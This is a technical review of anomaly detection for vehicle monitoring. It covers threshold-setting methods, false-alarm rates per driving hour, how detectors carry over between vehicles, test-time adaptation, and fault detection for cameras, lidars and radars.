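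Özer and colleagues used POT for STREAM-VAE with the settings 0.001 and 0.0001, which appear to be the share of scores above u and the target p. Their data set has 40,000 records, so no more than about 40 scores could lie above u. When too few do, they use a plain quantile instead. They also chose the model's settings, without using labels, to keep the healthy scores from having a heavy tail. If p = 0.0001 held exactly, a monitor that scores ten windows a second would still raise 3.6 false alarms an hour.

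POT also assumes that the scores come from one unchanging distribution and are roughly independent. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so 40 high scores may come from only two or three moments of driving.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods don't assume any particular shape for the tail. They compare a new score with n scores from healthy data and calculate a p-value:

p = (1 + number of healthy scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1)

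The system raises an alarm if p is at most α, the false positive rate the engineer accepts. With 999 healthy scores and α = 0.01, it raises an alarm when the new score is among the ten highest of all 1,000. If the new window is healthy and comes from the same conditions as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores would not change their joint probability. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the argument works for any detector, good or bad, because the guarantee comes from comparing scores. It also notes that exchangeability is not always realistic, for example when the order of the data carries information. Order usually does carry information in driving data, since one motorway window is likely to follow another.

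Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, relax this assumption by giving each earlier score a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, higher for scores that resemble current conditions. The bound on the false alarm rate then becomes

P(false alarm) ≤ α + Σᵢ wᵢ·dᵢ / (W + 1)

W is the sum of the weights. The term dᵢ is 0 when swapping the new score with score i leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and it grows as the two become less interchangeable. Giving low weights to scores from different conditions keeps the weighted sum of the dᵢ small. The method learns the weights from past data by choosing those that spread the p-values of earlier windows as evenly as possible between 0 and 1.

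The weights also limit how rare a false alarm can be. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(W + 1), where W is the sum of the weights. If α is set below that, the threshold is infinite and the system never raises an alarm. If a monitor scores ten windows a second and each weight is 0.999 times that of the next newer window, the weights add up to at most 1,000, so the lowest usable α is about 0.1%, or 36 false alarms an hour. If the weights halve every hour, the lowest rate is about 0.7 an hour, but the threshold adapts more slowly when the weather or the road changes. Without weighting, guaranteeing one false alarm per 1,000 hours requires about 1,000 hours of healthy driving for comparison.

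An adaptive threshold may also adapt to a slow fault. If a steering sensor goes out of adjustment over a month, its anomaly scores rise gradually, and the threshold, which is set from recent scores, rises with them. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) has a similar weakness because it responds only to sudden rises in the anomaly score. It uses α = 0.001 on data sampled every ten seconds, which gives about one false alarm every three hours. A car monitor with the same α and ten windows a second would raise one every 100 seconds.

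The guarantee also does not cover harmless situations that were missing from the healthy data. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) set conformal thresholds for a robot monitor and still got alarms for harmless changes, such as a person walking in the background. They added a model that interprets images and text to dismiss such alarms, which reduced false alarms but caused the monitor to miss a few real failures.

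### Oracle thresholds

Many published F1-scores rest on a threshold that no engineer could have chosen in advance. The researcher tries every threshold θ on the test data and reports the best result:

oracle F1 = max over θ of F1(alarms where score ≥ θ)

*Detecting the Undetectable* defends this as standard practice because it compares the quality of the anomaly scores without distortion from a poor threshold method. That is a fair reason when ranking detectors, but the result is an upper limit under perfect tuning, as Yang and colleagues describe it, and is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in a car. Correia and colleagues argue in *DQS* that methods that set their threshold with labels are technically supervised, even if their papers call them unsupervised.

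Oracle F1 is more useful when reported with the F1 achieved at a label-free threshold. *CRAFTIIF* (2026) uses the gap between the two to diagnose poor results. If the oracle F1 is high and the achieved F1 is low, the problem is the threshold. If even the oracle F1 is low, the anomaly scores don't separate faults from normal data. The two F1 values are comparable only if they follow the same scoring rule. On one data set, CRAFTIIF's achieved F1 of 0.641 is higher than its oracle F1 of 0.527 because only the achieved F1 uses point adjustment. With point adjustment, the oracle F1 is 0.887.

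Correia and colleagues tested eight detectors on *PATH*, a dataset of simulated electric-car recordings, using both a threshold set from unlabelled recordings and the oracle threshold. The gap between the two sets of results was very large. The table shows four of the detectors, with a second entry for TeVAE trained on clean data.

| Detector | Training data | F1, label-free | F1, oracle | Recall, label-free | Recall, oracle |
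|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeVAE | Contaminated | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| OmniAnomaly | Contaminated | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| VS-VAE | Contaminated | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| SIS-VAE | Contaminated | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| TeVAE | Clean | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

With contaminated data, no detector reached a label-free F1 above 0.06. Each test set has about 95 faulty runs, so TeVAE's recall of 0.01 means it found about one of them. The team explains that faulty recordings had pushed the threshold up. With clean data, the label-free threshold was strict but usable, with a precision of 0.95.

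A threshold can also fail when the scores are excellent. *FourStat* (2026) compared threshold methods on series where some threshold separates the anomaly from everything else, giving an oracle F1 of 1. The static rule in the table flags scores more than five standard deviations above the mean. EVT, like POT, is based on extreme value theory.

| Anomaly type | Static rule | Quantile | POT | EVT |
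|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local peak or drop | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Change of frequency | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Flat stretch | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Reversed cycle | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

POT beats the quantile on all nine anomaly types in the study, but no method scores above 0.77 on any of them. EVT is best on reversed cycles and by far the worst on flat stretches, so an engineer who doesn't know which faults to expect can't tell which method to use.

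Özer and colleagues got better results with POT on their eight-channel car data, where STREAM-VAE reached a point-adjusted F1 of 0.794 at the POT threshold and 0.857 at the oracle threshold. On server data, the two scores were 0.493 and 0.935. The small gap on the car data is encouraging, but the team calibrated the threshold on windows it knew to be normal.

A few labelled recordings can help set the threshold. In *DQS*, a technician labels one, five or ten recordings at a time, and a program searches for the threshold that works best on them. The program picks the recordings whose score curves differ most from those already labelled. On the *PATH* data, this and every other selection method tested beat the label-free threshold, even when some labels were wrong. About 8% of those recordings are faulty, so ten random ones include at least one fault 57% of the time. If one recording in 1,000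 were faulty, the chance would be 1%.

### From windows to hours

A monitor that scores ten windows a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 36 healthy windows every hour. Suppose that the car has one fault per 1,000 hours, which lasts ten seconds, and that the detector flags every window of it. The flags over those 1,000 hours are

| | Flagged windows |
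|---|---|
| During the fault | 100 |
| During healthy driving | about 36,000 |

The detector catches every fault and correctly classifies 99.9% of healthy windows, but only 100 of its 36,100 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.3%.

The same detector looks excellent on a test set. In the eight-channel Mercedes-Benz data, 8.94% of the records are anomalous, so out of 100,000 windows the detector would flag all 8,940 anomalous ones and about 91 of the 91,060 normal ones, for a precision of 8,940/9,031, or 99%. Precision is higher than on the road only because anomalies are about 32,000 times more common in the test data. To reach even 50% precision on the road, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0003%.

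These figures are counts of windows, but a driver or analyst would notice separate alarms. Neighbouring windows overlap, so false flags tend to come in runs. If a typical run lasts two seconds, 36 flagged windows an hour amount to about 1.8 separate alarms an hour. With one real fault per 1,000 hours, that is about 1,800 false alarms for each real fault.

The number of decisions per hour matters as much as the false positive rate. EngineAD's threshold is set for a rate of 5%, 50 times the rate in the example, but the detector makes only 12 decisions an hour because each segment lasts five minutes. If healthy driving looks like the training data, it flags one segment in 20, or one every 100 minutes. A truck that drives eight hours a day would produce about five false alarms a day, and the fleet of 25 would produce about 120. That is far too many for an engine fault that might occur a few times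 a year, though an operator could watch for trucks whose alarms suddenly become more frequent.

### Waiting before raising the alarm

A persistence filter raises an alarm only if the score stays above the threshold for some time. If false flags were independent, requiring two in a row would cut a rate of 0.1% to one in a million, or about one false alarm every 28 hours at ten readings a second. But with overlapping windows of 100 steps, a single odd reading stays in the input for 100 consecutive windows, or ten seconds, so filters are much less effective than this calculation suggests.

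The car also keeps moving during the wait, covering about 14 metres per second at 50 km/h and 36 at 130 km/h. Any delay before the score crosses the threshold adds to this distance. The wait hardly matters for a slowly failing engine sensor.

Hysteresis is a related method that starts an alarm at a higher threshold and ends it at a lower one, so a score that hovers around one value doesn't keep setting off new alarms. *Gating Before Commitment* (Xu and Sankar, 2026) uses thresholds of 0.35 and 0.25 for a monitor that checks whether a car's planned manoeuvre fits what other road users seem to intend. It also smooths the score, adding 30% of the new value to 70% of the old one in each 0.1-second cycle. If the raw score jumps from 0 to 1, the smoothed score is 0.30 after one cycle and 0.51 after two, so it passes the 0.35 threshold 0.1 seconds later than the raw score would.

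One test of the monitor replayed a real accident in which a car drifted off a rural road after an oncoming pickup had passed. The car left its lane corridor about 230 milliseconds after it began to drift, and the monitor reacted after about 70 milliseconds. A one-second persistence filter would have raised the alarm when the car was already off the road.

For less urgent hazards, the filter can be worth the delay. *LSRE* (2025), a system that recognises risky situations, flagged 8.29% of frames during 30 minutes of normal driving in a simulator, which amounts to about two and a half minutes of false warnings. Adding a hysteresis filter reduced this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds. Those 18 seconds could be a single false alarm or dozens of short ones, which a passenger would experience very differently.

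### Measured false-alarm rates

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 report false alarms per hour, and even fewer report them per kilometre. The closest measurements come mostly from monitors designed to detect dangerous situations rather than sensor faults.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, come closest to what a car maker would need. Their monitor, trained on labelled examples, predicts whether the planned path will bring the car too close to another road user. They count a run of consecutive alarms as one event, which is false if no such conflict occurs during it or in the following three seconds. With one false alarm every two minutes, their better version detected between 34% and 54% of the conflicts, depending on which driving system it monitored. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. They say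 they couldn't measure rates as low as one false alarm an hour because their test data contain only 50 minutes of driving.

The first version of Xu and Sankar's detector raised nine false alarms in 5.9 minutes of ordinary driving. All nine came from a rule that counted the model's uncertainty as half a conflict. After they changed that rule and added the hysteresis, the rate fell to 0.341 a minute, or about 20 an hour.

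The false positive rate of an anomaly detector trained without labels can be roughly converted into false alarms per hour. Fertig and colleagues' monitor evaluates each tracked road user as a whole, and its test set has 3,841 of them. If that test set covers about 50 minutes of driving, like the data Xiong and colleagues used, a false positive rate of 1% would mean up to 46 false alarms an hour. These alarms would take up analysts' time but wouldn't make the car brake, because the monitor never intervenes.

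A false-alarm percentage alone doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise per hour of driving. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports that one alarm setting detected 57.1% of driver takeovers, with a false-alarm rate of 5.3% when counted over short intervals and 10.0% when counted over windows. The paper cautions that neither false-alarm percentage is a rate per driving hour.

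The *PATH* results allow a rough estimate for faults in a car's own signals. Each test set has about 1,091 normal runs averaging 20 minutes, or roughly 365 hours. With clean training data and the label-free threshold, TeVAE found about 49 of the 95 faulty runs, and its precision of 0.95 implies two or three false alarms, or about one every 140 hours. That is far better than any of the other monitors. With the oracle threshold, it found about 72 faulty runs but raised a false alarm roughly every 37 hours. Even at the lower rate, if a car had one fault per 1,000 hours, the monitor would raise about seven false alarms in that time and have about a 52% chance of detecting the fault, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real. The false alarm rate would probably be higher on real roads, because the simulated test runs repeat the same 33 speed profiles as the training runs.

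Showing that a detector rarely raises false alarms takes a lot of driving. If it raises none in T hours, and false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/T at 95% confidence. Fifty minutes without a false alarm therefore only rules out rates above 3.6 an hour. Showing that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours would take 3,000 hours without a false alarm, or about 120,000 km at an average of 40 km/h. AxonAD's vehicle test, which probably lasted not much more than an hour, was far too short to show this.

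Engineers can measure a new detector's false-alarm rate without affecting any car by running it over old fleet recordings, and fleet archives are long enough for this. If the 25 trucks in EngineAD each drove eight hours on 120 days, they recorded 24,000 hours. Hojjati and colleagues report an F1-score for each truck and detector, but readers can't tell from these scores how often a detector would have raised an alarm on a healthy truck.

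## Does a detector carry over to another vehicle or data set?

A detector learns normal readings from particular vehicles over a particular period. On another car, or on the same car a year later, healthy driving can look different, so the detector may raise more false alarms or miss more faults. Few vehicle studies have trained a detector on some cars and tested it on others, so most of the evidence is indirect.

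### Why normal readings change

Özer and colleagues point out that traffic, surroundings and the driver all change a vehicle's signals. Gear changes, sudden loads and the move from city to motorway change them abruptly. In a self-driving car, software replaces the driver's habits, but an update that makes the car brake earlier would change brake torque and battery current across the fleet overnight. Updates can also disrupt data recording. The *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024), which covers a fleet of trucks, mentions software updates to control units in connection with lost data.

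Correia and colleagues separate changes that reverse from changes that don't. A battery warms up and discharges during a trip, then cools and recharges, but its ageing is permanent. Their powertrain detector, TeVAE, doesn't model ageing. Even reversible changes can hide a fault. When they plot a healthy recording against one with the wrong wheel diameter, the most obvious differences are in battery voltage, temperature and charge. These differences are normal, because the battery started in a different state. The fault affects only the vehicle speed.

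A detector can appear to find faults when it is only recognising a vehicle's age. Geglio, Hedayati and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Convolutional Autoencoder for Assessment of Anomalies in Multi-stream Sensor Data*, trained an autoencoder on hybrid Ford cars with new batteries. They tested it on held-out drives with new batteries and on 150 drives with faulty battery connections, in cars about three years old. Averaged over a whole drive, the reconstruction error separated the two groups perfectly. But every faulty car was also an old car, so a detector that recognised only age would have scored just as well. Testing on drives with old, healthy batteries would have shown whether the detector was responding to age or to the fault.

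### When a change looks exactly like a fault

Sometimes no model can distinguish a fault from a harmless change in the vehicle using the signals it receives. Suppose a detector monitors motor torque and acceleration in a car that weighs 1,500 kg. With 300 kg of passengers and luggage, the car needs 20% more torque for the same acceleration, ignoring air resistance. An empty car whose torque sensor reads 20% too high produces the same readings, so a detector that accepts the loaded car must also accept the faulty sensor.

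More information can help tell whether luggage or a sensor error changed a reading. Luggage is loaded and unloaded while the car is parked, whereas a sensor error can begin on the road and persist after the passengers get out. A suspension sensor would measure the extra weight directly. *Out of Context* (2026) argues that most detectors don't use this kind of information because they compare every reading with one fixed model of normal behavior, whatever the conditions.

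Another option is to assume that a machine healthy just before a change in operating conditions is still healthy just after it. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) makes this assumption for machines that switch between known loads, speeds and temperatures. The assumption is usually true, but it fails when the switch itself causes damage, for example when a worn bearing breaks under a higher load.

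### Twenty-five trucks of the same model

EngineAD, the truck data set whose faults technicians labelled, shows how much results can vary within one fleet. Hojjati and colleagues trained nine detectors separately on each truck, using 70% of its normal five-minute segments. They tested on the other 30% and all of that truck's anomalous segments. The table shows F1 for four of the nine detectors.

| Truck | k-means | Isolation Forest | One-class SVM | Autoencoder |
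|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

All nine detectors have mean scores of 0.64 or 0.65, so the choice of detector hardly matters on average. Scores depend far more on the truck. K-means ranges from 0.93 on truck 19 to 0.21 on truck 25, while the best and worst detectors are within 0.05 of each other on 16 of the 25 trucks.

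Part of that range may have nothing to do with how hard the faults are to find. The share of anomalous segments in the test set differs from truck to truck, and the paper doesn't report it. For a detector with recall r and false positive rate f, on data with a prevalence of γ,

F1 = 2rγ / (rγ + γ + f · (1 − γ))

A detector that finds 80% of the anomalous segments and flags 5% of the normal ones on every truck would have an F1 of 0.88 on a truck where 70% of the test segments are anomalous, 0.58 where 5% are, and 0.24 where 1% are. These scores cover most of the range that k-means covers, even though the detector is equally good on all three trucks.

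The autoencoder's results suggest that the worst trucks are difficult. It has the best score on all seven trucks where k-means is below 0.5, but the worst score on trucks 1 and 23, where the other detectors do well. The network is large and its threshold comes from its own training data, so it probably flags more new segments, both normal and anomalous, than the other detectors do. That would lower F1 if anomalies were rare, but raise it if anomalies were common and the other detectors missed most of them. If half the test segments were anomalous, for example, raising recall from 12% to 27% would lift F1 from 0.21 to 0.38, even if the false positive rate tripled from 5% to 15%. Those scores are close to those of k-means and the autoencoder on truck 25. Hojjati and colleagues suggest instead that the autoencoder learned more complex patterns of normal driving, which is also possible.

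They take the variation as a sign that detectors don't generalise well between vehicles. But they never ran one truck's model on another truck, so the experiment shows only that the same method works better on some trucks than on others. A model moved to another truck would probably do even worse, because that truck's normal readings would also differ from those in its training data. Anyone can now run that test, because McGill University's *Datasets* page offers EngineAD for download without an access request.

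### From public data to a car

Özer and colleagues ran the same detectors on the 180 multichannel series of TSB-AD, a public data set, and on their own 19-channel vehicle recording. Their detector, AxonAD, had the highest AUC-PR and AUC-ROC on both, but the other detectors ranked differently on the two.

| Detector | Public AUC-PR | Public AUC-ROC | Vehicle AUC-PR | Vehicle AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
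| OmniAnomaly | 0.372 | 0.744 | 0.041 | 0.459 |
| USAD | 0.363 | 0.738 | 0.040 | 0.470 |
| SISVAE | 0.323 | 0.759 | 0.128 | 0.586 |
| VSVAE | 0.290 | 0.709 | 0.100 | 0.617 |
| TFTResidual | 0.250 | 0.710 | 0.071 | 0.644 |
| LSTMAD | 0.248 | 0.597 | 0.082 | 0.651 |

OmniAnomaly has the highest public AUC-PR of the 13 baselines in the paper's main tables. On the vehicle, its AUC-ROC of 0.459 is the lowest of the 13 and below the 0.5 expected from guessing. LSTMAD has the lowest AUC-ROC on public data and the highest on the vehicle. Across all 13 baselines, the rank correlation between the public and vehicle results is about −0.24 for AUC-ROC and −0.09 for AUC-PR. With so few detectors, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so these results give no evidence that choosing a baseline by its public score works better than picking one at random.

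Before the test, the team compared the vehicle recording's normal data with the public series on properties such as scale, shape and how strongly each reading depends on earlier ones. The recording ranked near the middle, at the 45th percentile by one distance measure and the 55th by another. Having typical normal data therefore didn't predict which detectors would work. The faults probably made the difference, since the team says coordination breaks dominate in the vehicle recording, while most public anomalies are visible in a single channel.

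This is only one recording, and Özer and colleagues describe what appears to be the same one as an industrial case study, not a validation across a fleet. Detectors also fail on many of the public series, which their averages don't show. OmniAnomaly's AUC-ROC has a standard deviation of 0.25 across those series, so its 0.459 on the vehicle is only a little more than one standard deviation below its average. The vehicle may be one more series on which it does badly. In cloud computing, *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) similarly found that no detector was best everywhere, and that robustness depended more on how stable the data were than on how complex the model was.

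### A separate model for each vehicle

The simplest remedy is to train a new model for every vehicle, as in EngineAD, but collecting enough healthy driving data takes time. Correia and colleagues trained TeVAE on different amounts of data from a single powertrain, which gives an estimate of how much is needed. With the best possible threshold, its F1 was 0.61 after one hour of data, 0.74 after eight hours and 0.77 after 64. With a threshold set without labels, it was 0.20, 0.37 and 0.69. The model therefore improved little after eight hours, but setting a good threshold without labels took about 64.

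A robotaxi that drives eight hours a day would collect 64 hours of data in just over a week, while a private car driven an hour a day would need about two months. Collecting enough data on real roads would probably take longer, because the test bench repeated the same eight driving patterns. More hours of summer driving would also leave winter conditions out of the training data.

How the data are scaled also matters. If engineers standardise each car's signals separately, a temperature sensor that has read 3 °C too high since the factory looks normal, because its error becomes part of the car's average. Standardising over the whole fleet keeps the error visible, but it also makes a truck that always carries heavy loads look abnormal. EngineAD does both, applying scaling and PCA fitted on the whole fleet, then a second scaling fitted on each truck's training data, which removes constant differences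 between trucks.

A single threshold for the whole fleet raises the same difficulty. When Özer and colleagues tested STREAM-VAE on public data, they used the automatic POT method to set thresholds but still chose different settings for three groups of servers.

### Comparing vehicles with each other

A detector can also compare the vehicles in a fleet with one another. *A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines* (2019) compares similar machines over the same short period, groups those that behave alike and treats machines outside the majority as suspect. A change that affects every vehicle equally, such as a cold week or a software update, then causes no alarm.

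The method assumes that most machines are healthy and work under comparable conditions. If six of 25 identical trucks work in the mountains, their engines will run hotter and they will look anomalous. The method therefore lets engineers group machines by operating conditions first, so that mountain trucks are compared only with each other. The comparison is weak in small groups, and with two trucks it can't show which one is faulty. The method also misses a defect that most of the fleet shares, such as a bad batch of sensors fitted to every truck.

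*Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions* (Sun and Fink, 2025) distinguishes an operator's fleet, whose vehicles do similar work, from a manufacturer's, whose customers use the same design in very different places. Comparing vehicles with one another works better in an operator's fleet. For manufacturers, Sun and Fink warn that applying a model trained on a unit with plenty of recorded data directly to a new unit often causes many false alarms.

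### Updating the model on new data

A detector can also keep learning after its release, an approach called test-time adaptation. The obvious method is to update the model on new windows it classifies as normal. M2N2, one of the 13 baselines above, works this way.

Kim, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *CANDI*, argue that this ignores the most useful data, the healthy windows that raise false alarms. Their method keeps the main network fixed and trains only a small module that adjusts the network's input and output. It first stores compressed versions of healthy validation windows that scored above the threshold. If a new window also scores above the threshold and lies very close to a stored one, the method treats it as a false alarm and learns from it. It also learns from some windows with moderately high scores. In total it uses less than 2% of the test data.

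On the SWaT water-treatment data, with a threshold that 1% of healthy validation windows exceeded, the fixed detector had an AUC-ROC of 0.827. M2N2 raised this to 0.891 and CANDI to 0.890. F1 rose much more, from 0.287 to 0.700 with M2N2 and 0.738 with CANDI, which suggests that the shift had mainly pushed healthy windows over the threshold. Results on individual servers were less consistent. On one server, with a stricter threshold, CANDI had a higher AUC-ROC than M2N2 (0.922 against 0.901), but the threshold was again the problem, and CANDI's F1 was only 0.107, against 0.662 for M2N2.

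The main danger of updating a detector's normal value, as with an adaptive threshold, is that a slow fault comes to count as normal. Suppose a steering sensor drifts by 0.05° a day, and a detector raises an alarm when the reading differs from the normal value by more than 1°. If the normal value is fixed, the alarm comes after 20 days. If the detector moves its normal value a tenth of the way towards each day's reading, it never raises an alarm, because the difference levels off at 0.05/0.1 = 0.5°, even though the sensor is wrong by 3° after 60 days.

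Keeping faults out of a detector's updates does not guarantee that the updates help. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of an autoencoder on nine public data sets. One stayed fixed, one updated on readings with low anomaly scores, and one updated only on readings labelled normal, which no deployed system could do. They tested each version with four training set-ups and five random starting points, for 180 comparisons in all. Updating on low-scoring readings improved AUC-PR over the fixed version by more than 0.005 in 27 comparisons. Updating on readings labelled normal did so in 90, leaving half without a clear gain.

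The average effect of the label-based updates ranged from +45 percentage points on one data set to −9 on another, recorded by movement sensors on patients with Parkinson's disease. The updates always reduced the reconstruction error on the normal readings they used, yet AUC-PR fell in 75 of the 180 cases, perhaps because the updated models also became better at reconstructing anomalies. The 180 comparisons come from only nine data sets, so they are not independent and the proportions are rough. None of the data came from vehicles. On Özer and colleagues' vehicle recording, M2N2 reached an AUC-PR of 0.065, compared with about 0.044 for guessing, so there is no sign yet that this kind of updating solves the problem for cars.

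### Telling the model about the conditions

The most promising remedy for cars is to separate the operating conditions from the car's response to them. Sun and Fink divide a machine's signals into control variables, which operators or control systems set, and sensor measurements, which show how the machine responds. Their model adapts to the two groups differently, treating a change in the control variables as new conditions and a measurement that no longer fits those conditions as a possible fault. In a car, speed, pedal position and outside temperature could describe the conditions, and motor torque and battery current the response. In tests on two industrial facilities that pump mixtures of fluids, the method detected faults better than existing adaptation methods.

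A physical model can do the same job if engineers know the equations. *SPECTRA* (2026), a monitor for structural damage, includes a test in which operating conditions change but the structure stays healthy. The statistical score exceeded its limit and would have raised a sustained false alarm. The difference between the measurements and the physical model's predictions changed by only about 0.1%, so the system raised no alarm. Wang and colleagues' car-following filter uses the same principle, since it predicts that a car will slow down when the car ahead does.

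Both approaches rely on the signals that describe the conditions. If the pedal sensor drifts, Sun and Fink's method could mistake the drift for a new driving style and adapt to it. Engineers therefore need a separate check on those signals, such as a second pedal sensor, before a detector can safely use them to account for unusual readings from other sensors.

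## How are failing cameras, lidars and radars detected?

The detectors described so far score signals such as speed, torque and steering angle. Cameras, lidars and radars produce far too many values for these detectors. The camera in the Boreas driving data, for example, produces ten 2448 × 2048-pixel images a second, or about 150 million colour values, whereas a STREAM-VAE window holds 800 numbers.

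Camera images and lidar scans are hard to check for anomalies partly because they are large. Their values also lack a usual range of the kind that vehicle speed has. The top left pixel of an image may show sky, a bridge or a lorry, depending on where the car is. A lidar scan is an unordered list of points whose length changes from scan to scan, so it has no fixed channels. Researchers therefore reduce each image or scan to something smaller before they look for anomalies. They may calculate features, which are numbers that summarise it, or follow the objects that the car's software has already found. They may also compare what two sensors measure at the same place.

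### Faults sorted by cause

In November 2026, Possenti and colleagues published a taxonomy that sorts camera, lidar and radar faults by cause rather than by the six fault shapes used for single signals, which describe a cracked lens poorly. They also released a toolkit with 94 programs that imitate the faults.

| Cause | Examples | Programs | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Cracked lens, dead pixels, weak laser, worn lidar scanner, dead radar antenna elements | 26 | Health indicators for each sensor |
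| Environment | Fog, dirt on the sensor window, low sun, interference from other lidars | 34 | Health indicators for each sensor |
| Calibration | Lidar knocked out of line, measurements that drift with temperature | 9 | Comparison between sensors |
| Software | Frozen or missing frames, wrong time stamps, a filter that discards valid echoes | 16 | Time stamps and frame order |
| Combination | Cracked lens that also fogs up, worn lidar scanner in fog | 9 | None specific |

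Combined faults can look like ordinary clutter in the scene, so a detector designed for single faults may miss them. Public driving datasets cover bad weather but contain few labelled hardware, calibration or software faults, so they help little with most of the faults in the table.

### Features of a whole scan

Rain makes a lidar scan sparser, noisier and dimmer. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner (2022), describes a detector that measures this effect. It turns each scan into a flat image of return brightness and passes the image through a neural network that works like Deep SVDD, except that training also pushes rainy scans away from the centre of the sphere. On simulated drives, the rank correlation between the detector's score and rainfall reached 0.82, where 1 means the two always rise together. Bogdoll and colleagues suspect that the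 method would also work for snow and fog, but the detector had to be trained on examples of rain.

*STARNet* (Darabi, Tayebati and colleagues, 2023) uses a score called likelihood regret to detect untrustworthy lidar and camera streams. The score measures how much the likelihood that a variational autoencoder gives an input rises when the encoder's output is tuned to that input. The rise is small for familiar inputs and large for strange ones. The likelihood alone can miss anomalies because it can be high for a very simple input, such as a nearly blank image. In simulations, discarding the streams that STARNet flagged made predictions about 10% more accurate.

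A newer detector uses features that engineers chose by hand. Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, built it for a ground robot that drives through smoky tunnels. For every lidar scan, it calculates twelve numbers:

- the number of points, and the number of three-metre cubes that contain any
- the mean, median, standard deviation and interquartile range of the point density in those cubes
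- the median and interquartile range of the brightness of the returns
- the age of the scan
- how far the centre of the point cloud has moved since the last scan
- how fast the robot is turning
- the distance between two estimates of the robot's position, one from lidar and one from radar

A recurrent autoencoder, trained only on healthy data, reconstructs windows of 100 scans. The anomaly score is the mean squared reconstruction error, averaged over the last 50 windows. When the score exceeds the 99th percentile of scores on healthy training windows, the robot switches from lidar to radar to estimate its position.

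These averages delay the alarm. In an example with invented numbers, each smoky scan has 20 times the error of a clear one, and the threshold is twice the clear-air average. Relative to that average, a window with k smoky scans has an error of 1 + 0.19·k, and the smoothed score after n smoky scans is 1 + 0.0019·n·(n + 1). The score passes the threshold of 2 at the 23rd smoky scan. The robot's lidar makes five scans a second, so the alarm comes about four and a half seconds after the smoke appears. A car at 50 km/h would cover more than 60 metres in that time.

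The autoencoder also has nothing to score if the lidar stops sending scans, so the team added a rule that needs no learning and raises an alarm when the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. Both checks were needed in tests in two smoke-filled tunnels, because scans kept arriving but got steadily worse in one and stopped in the other.

The robot switched to radar in both tunnels and made no unnecessary switch in clear air. Real smoke makes the test more convincing than a simulation, but there were only four drives, and the network had trained on one of the two tunnel shapes. The tunnels had no independent measurement of position, so the team compared the robot's estimated path with the lidar's path in clear air and with the radar's in smoke. Because the robot follows the radar after switching, close agreement in smoke shows that it switched in time but not that its estimated position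 was correct.

### When two sensors disagree

The gap between the lidar and radar positions is the only one of the twelve features that uses a second sensor to judge the lidar's measurements. *RACF* (2026) relies on such a comparison alone. It checks a distance d that the car estimates from a camera against the lidar range ℓ:

r = |d − (α·ℓ + β)|

w = clip((r − τ_low)/(τ_high − τ_low), 0, 1)^γ

α and β convert the lidar range to the camera's scale, r is the disagreement, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. The weight w decides how far the output moves from the measured distance to a repaired one. With limits of 1 m and 3 m and γ = 1, a disagreement of 2 m gives w = 0.5, so the output lies halfway between the two. The lidar triggers the repair but does not supply the new distance, because direct conversion from lidar range to camera distance proved very unstable. The system estimates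 α and β over a short stretch of data and then keeps them fixed for the run. If the camera already has a constant error at that point, the conversion absorbs it and r stays small.

Disagreement between sensors also doesn't reveal which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a smeared camera and a faulty radar can produce the same mismatch. It suggests using a model to predict the current scene from the previous frames and the car's own motion. The sensor that departs further from the prediction is probably the faulty one. This should work for a sudden fault, but dirt that builds up over an hour is harder to detect because the previous frames contain almost as much of it as the current one.

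The tunnel robot cannot tell which of its two position estimates is wrong. If its radar failed, the gap between the estimates would grow and could trigger an alarm, and the robot would then switch to the failed radar.

For calibration faults, comparing sensors may be the only option, since each sensor's data can look normal on its own. If a knock turns the lidar by 1°, a car 50 metres ahead appears about 0.87 metres to one side, roughly half its width. In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) detect this without calculating the angle. They use contrastive learning, which trains networks to give matching pairs similar features and mismatched pairs different ones. Their system then compares the features of a lidar scan and a camera image to classify the pair as calibrated or miscalibrated. This is easier to do in real time than estimating every calibration parameter, and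 they report better detection, speed and resource use than earlier methods.

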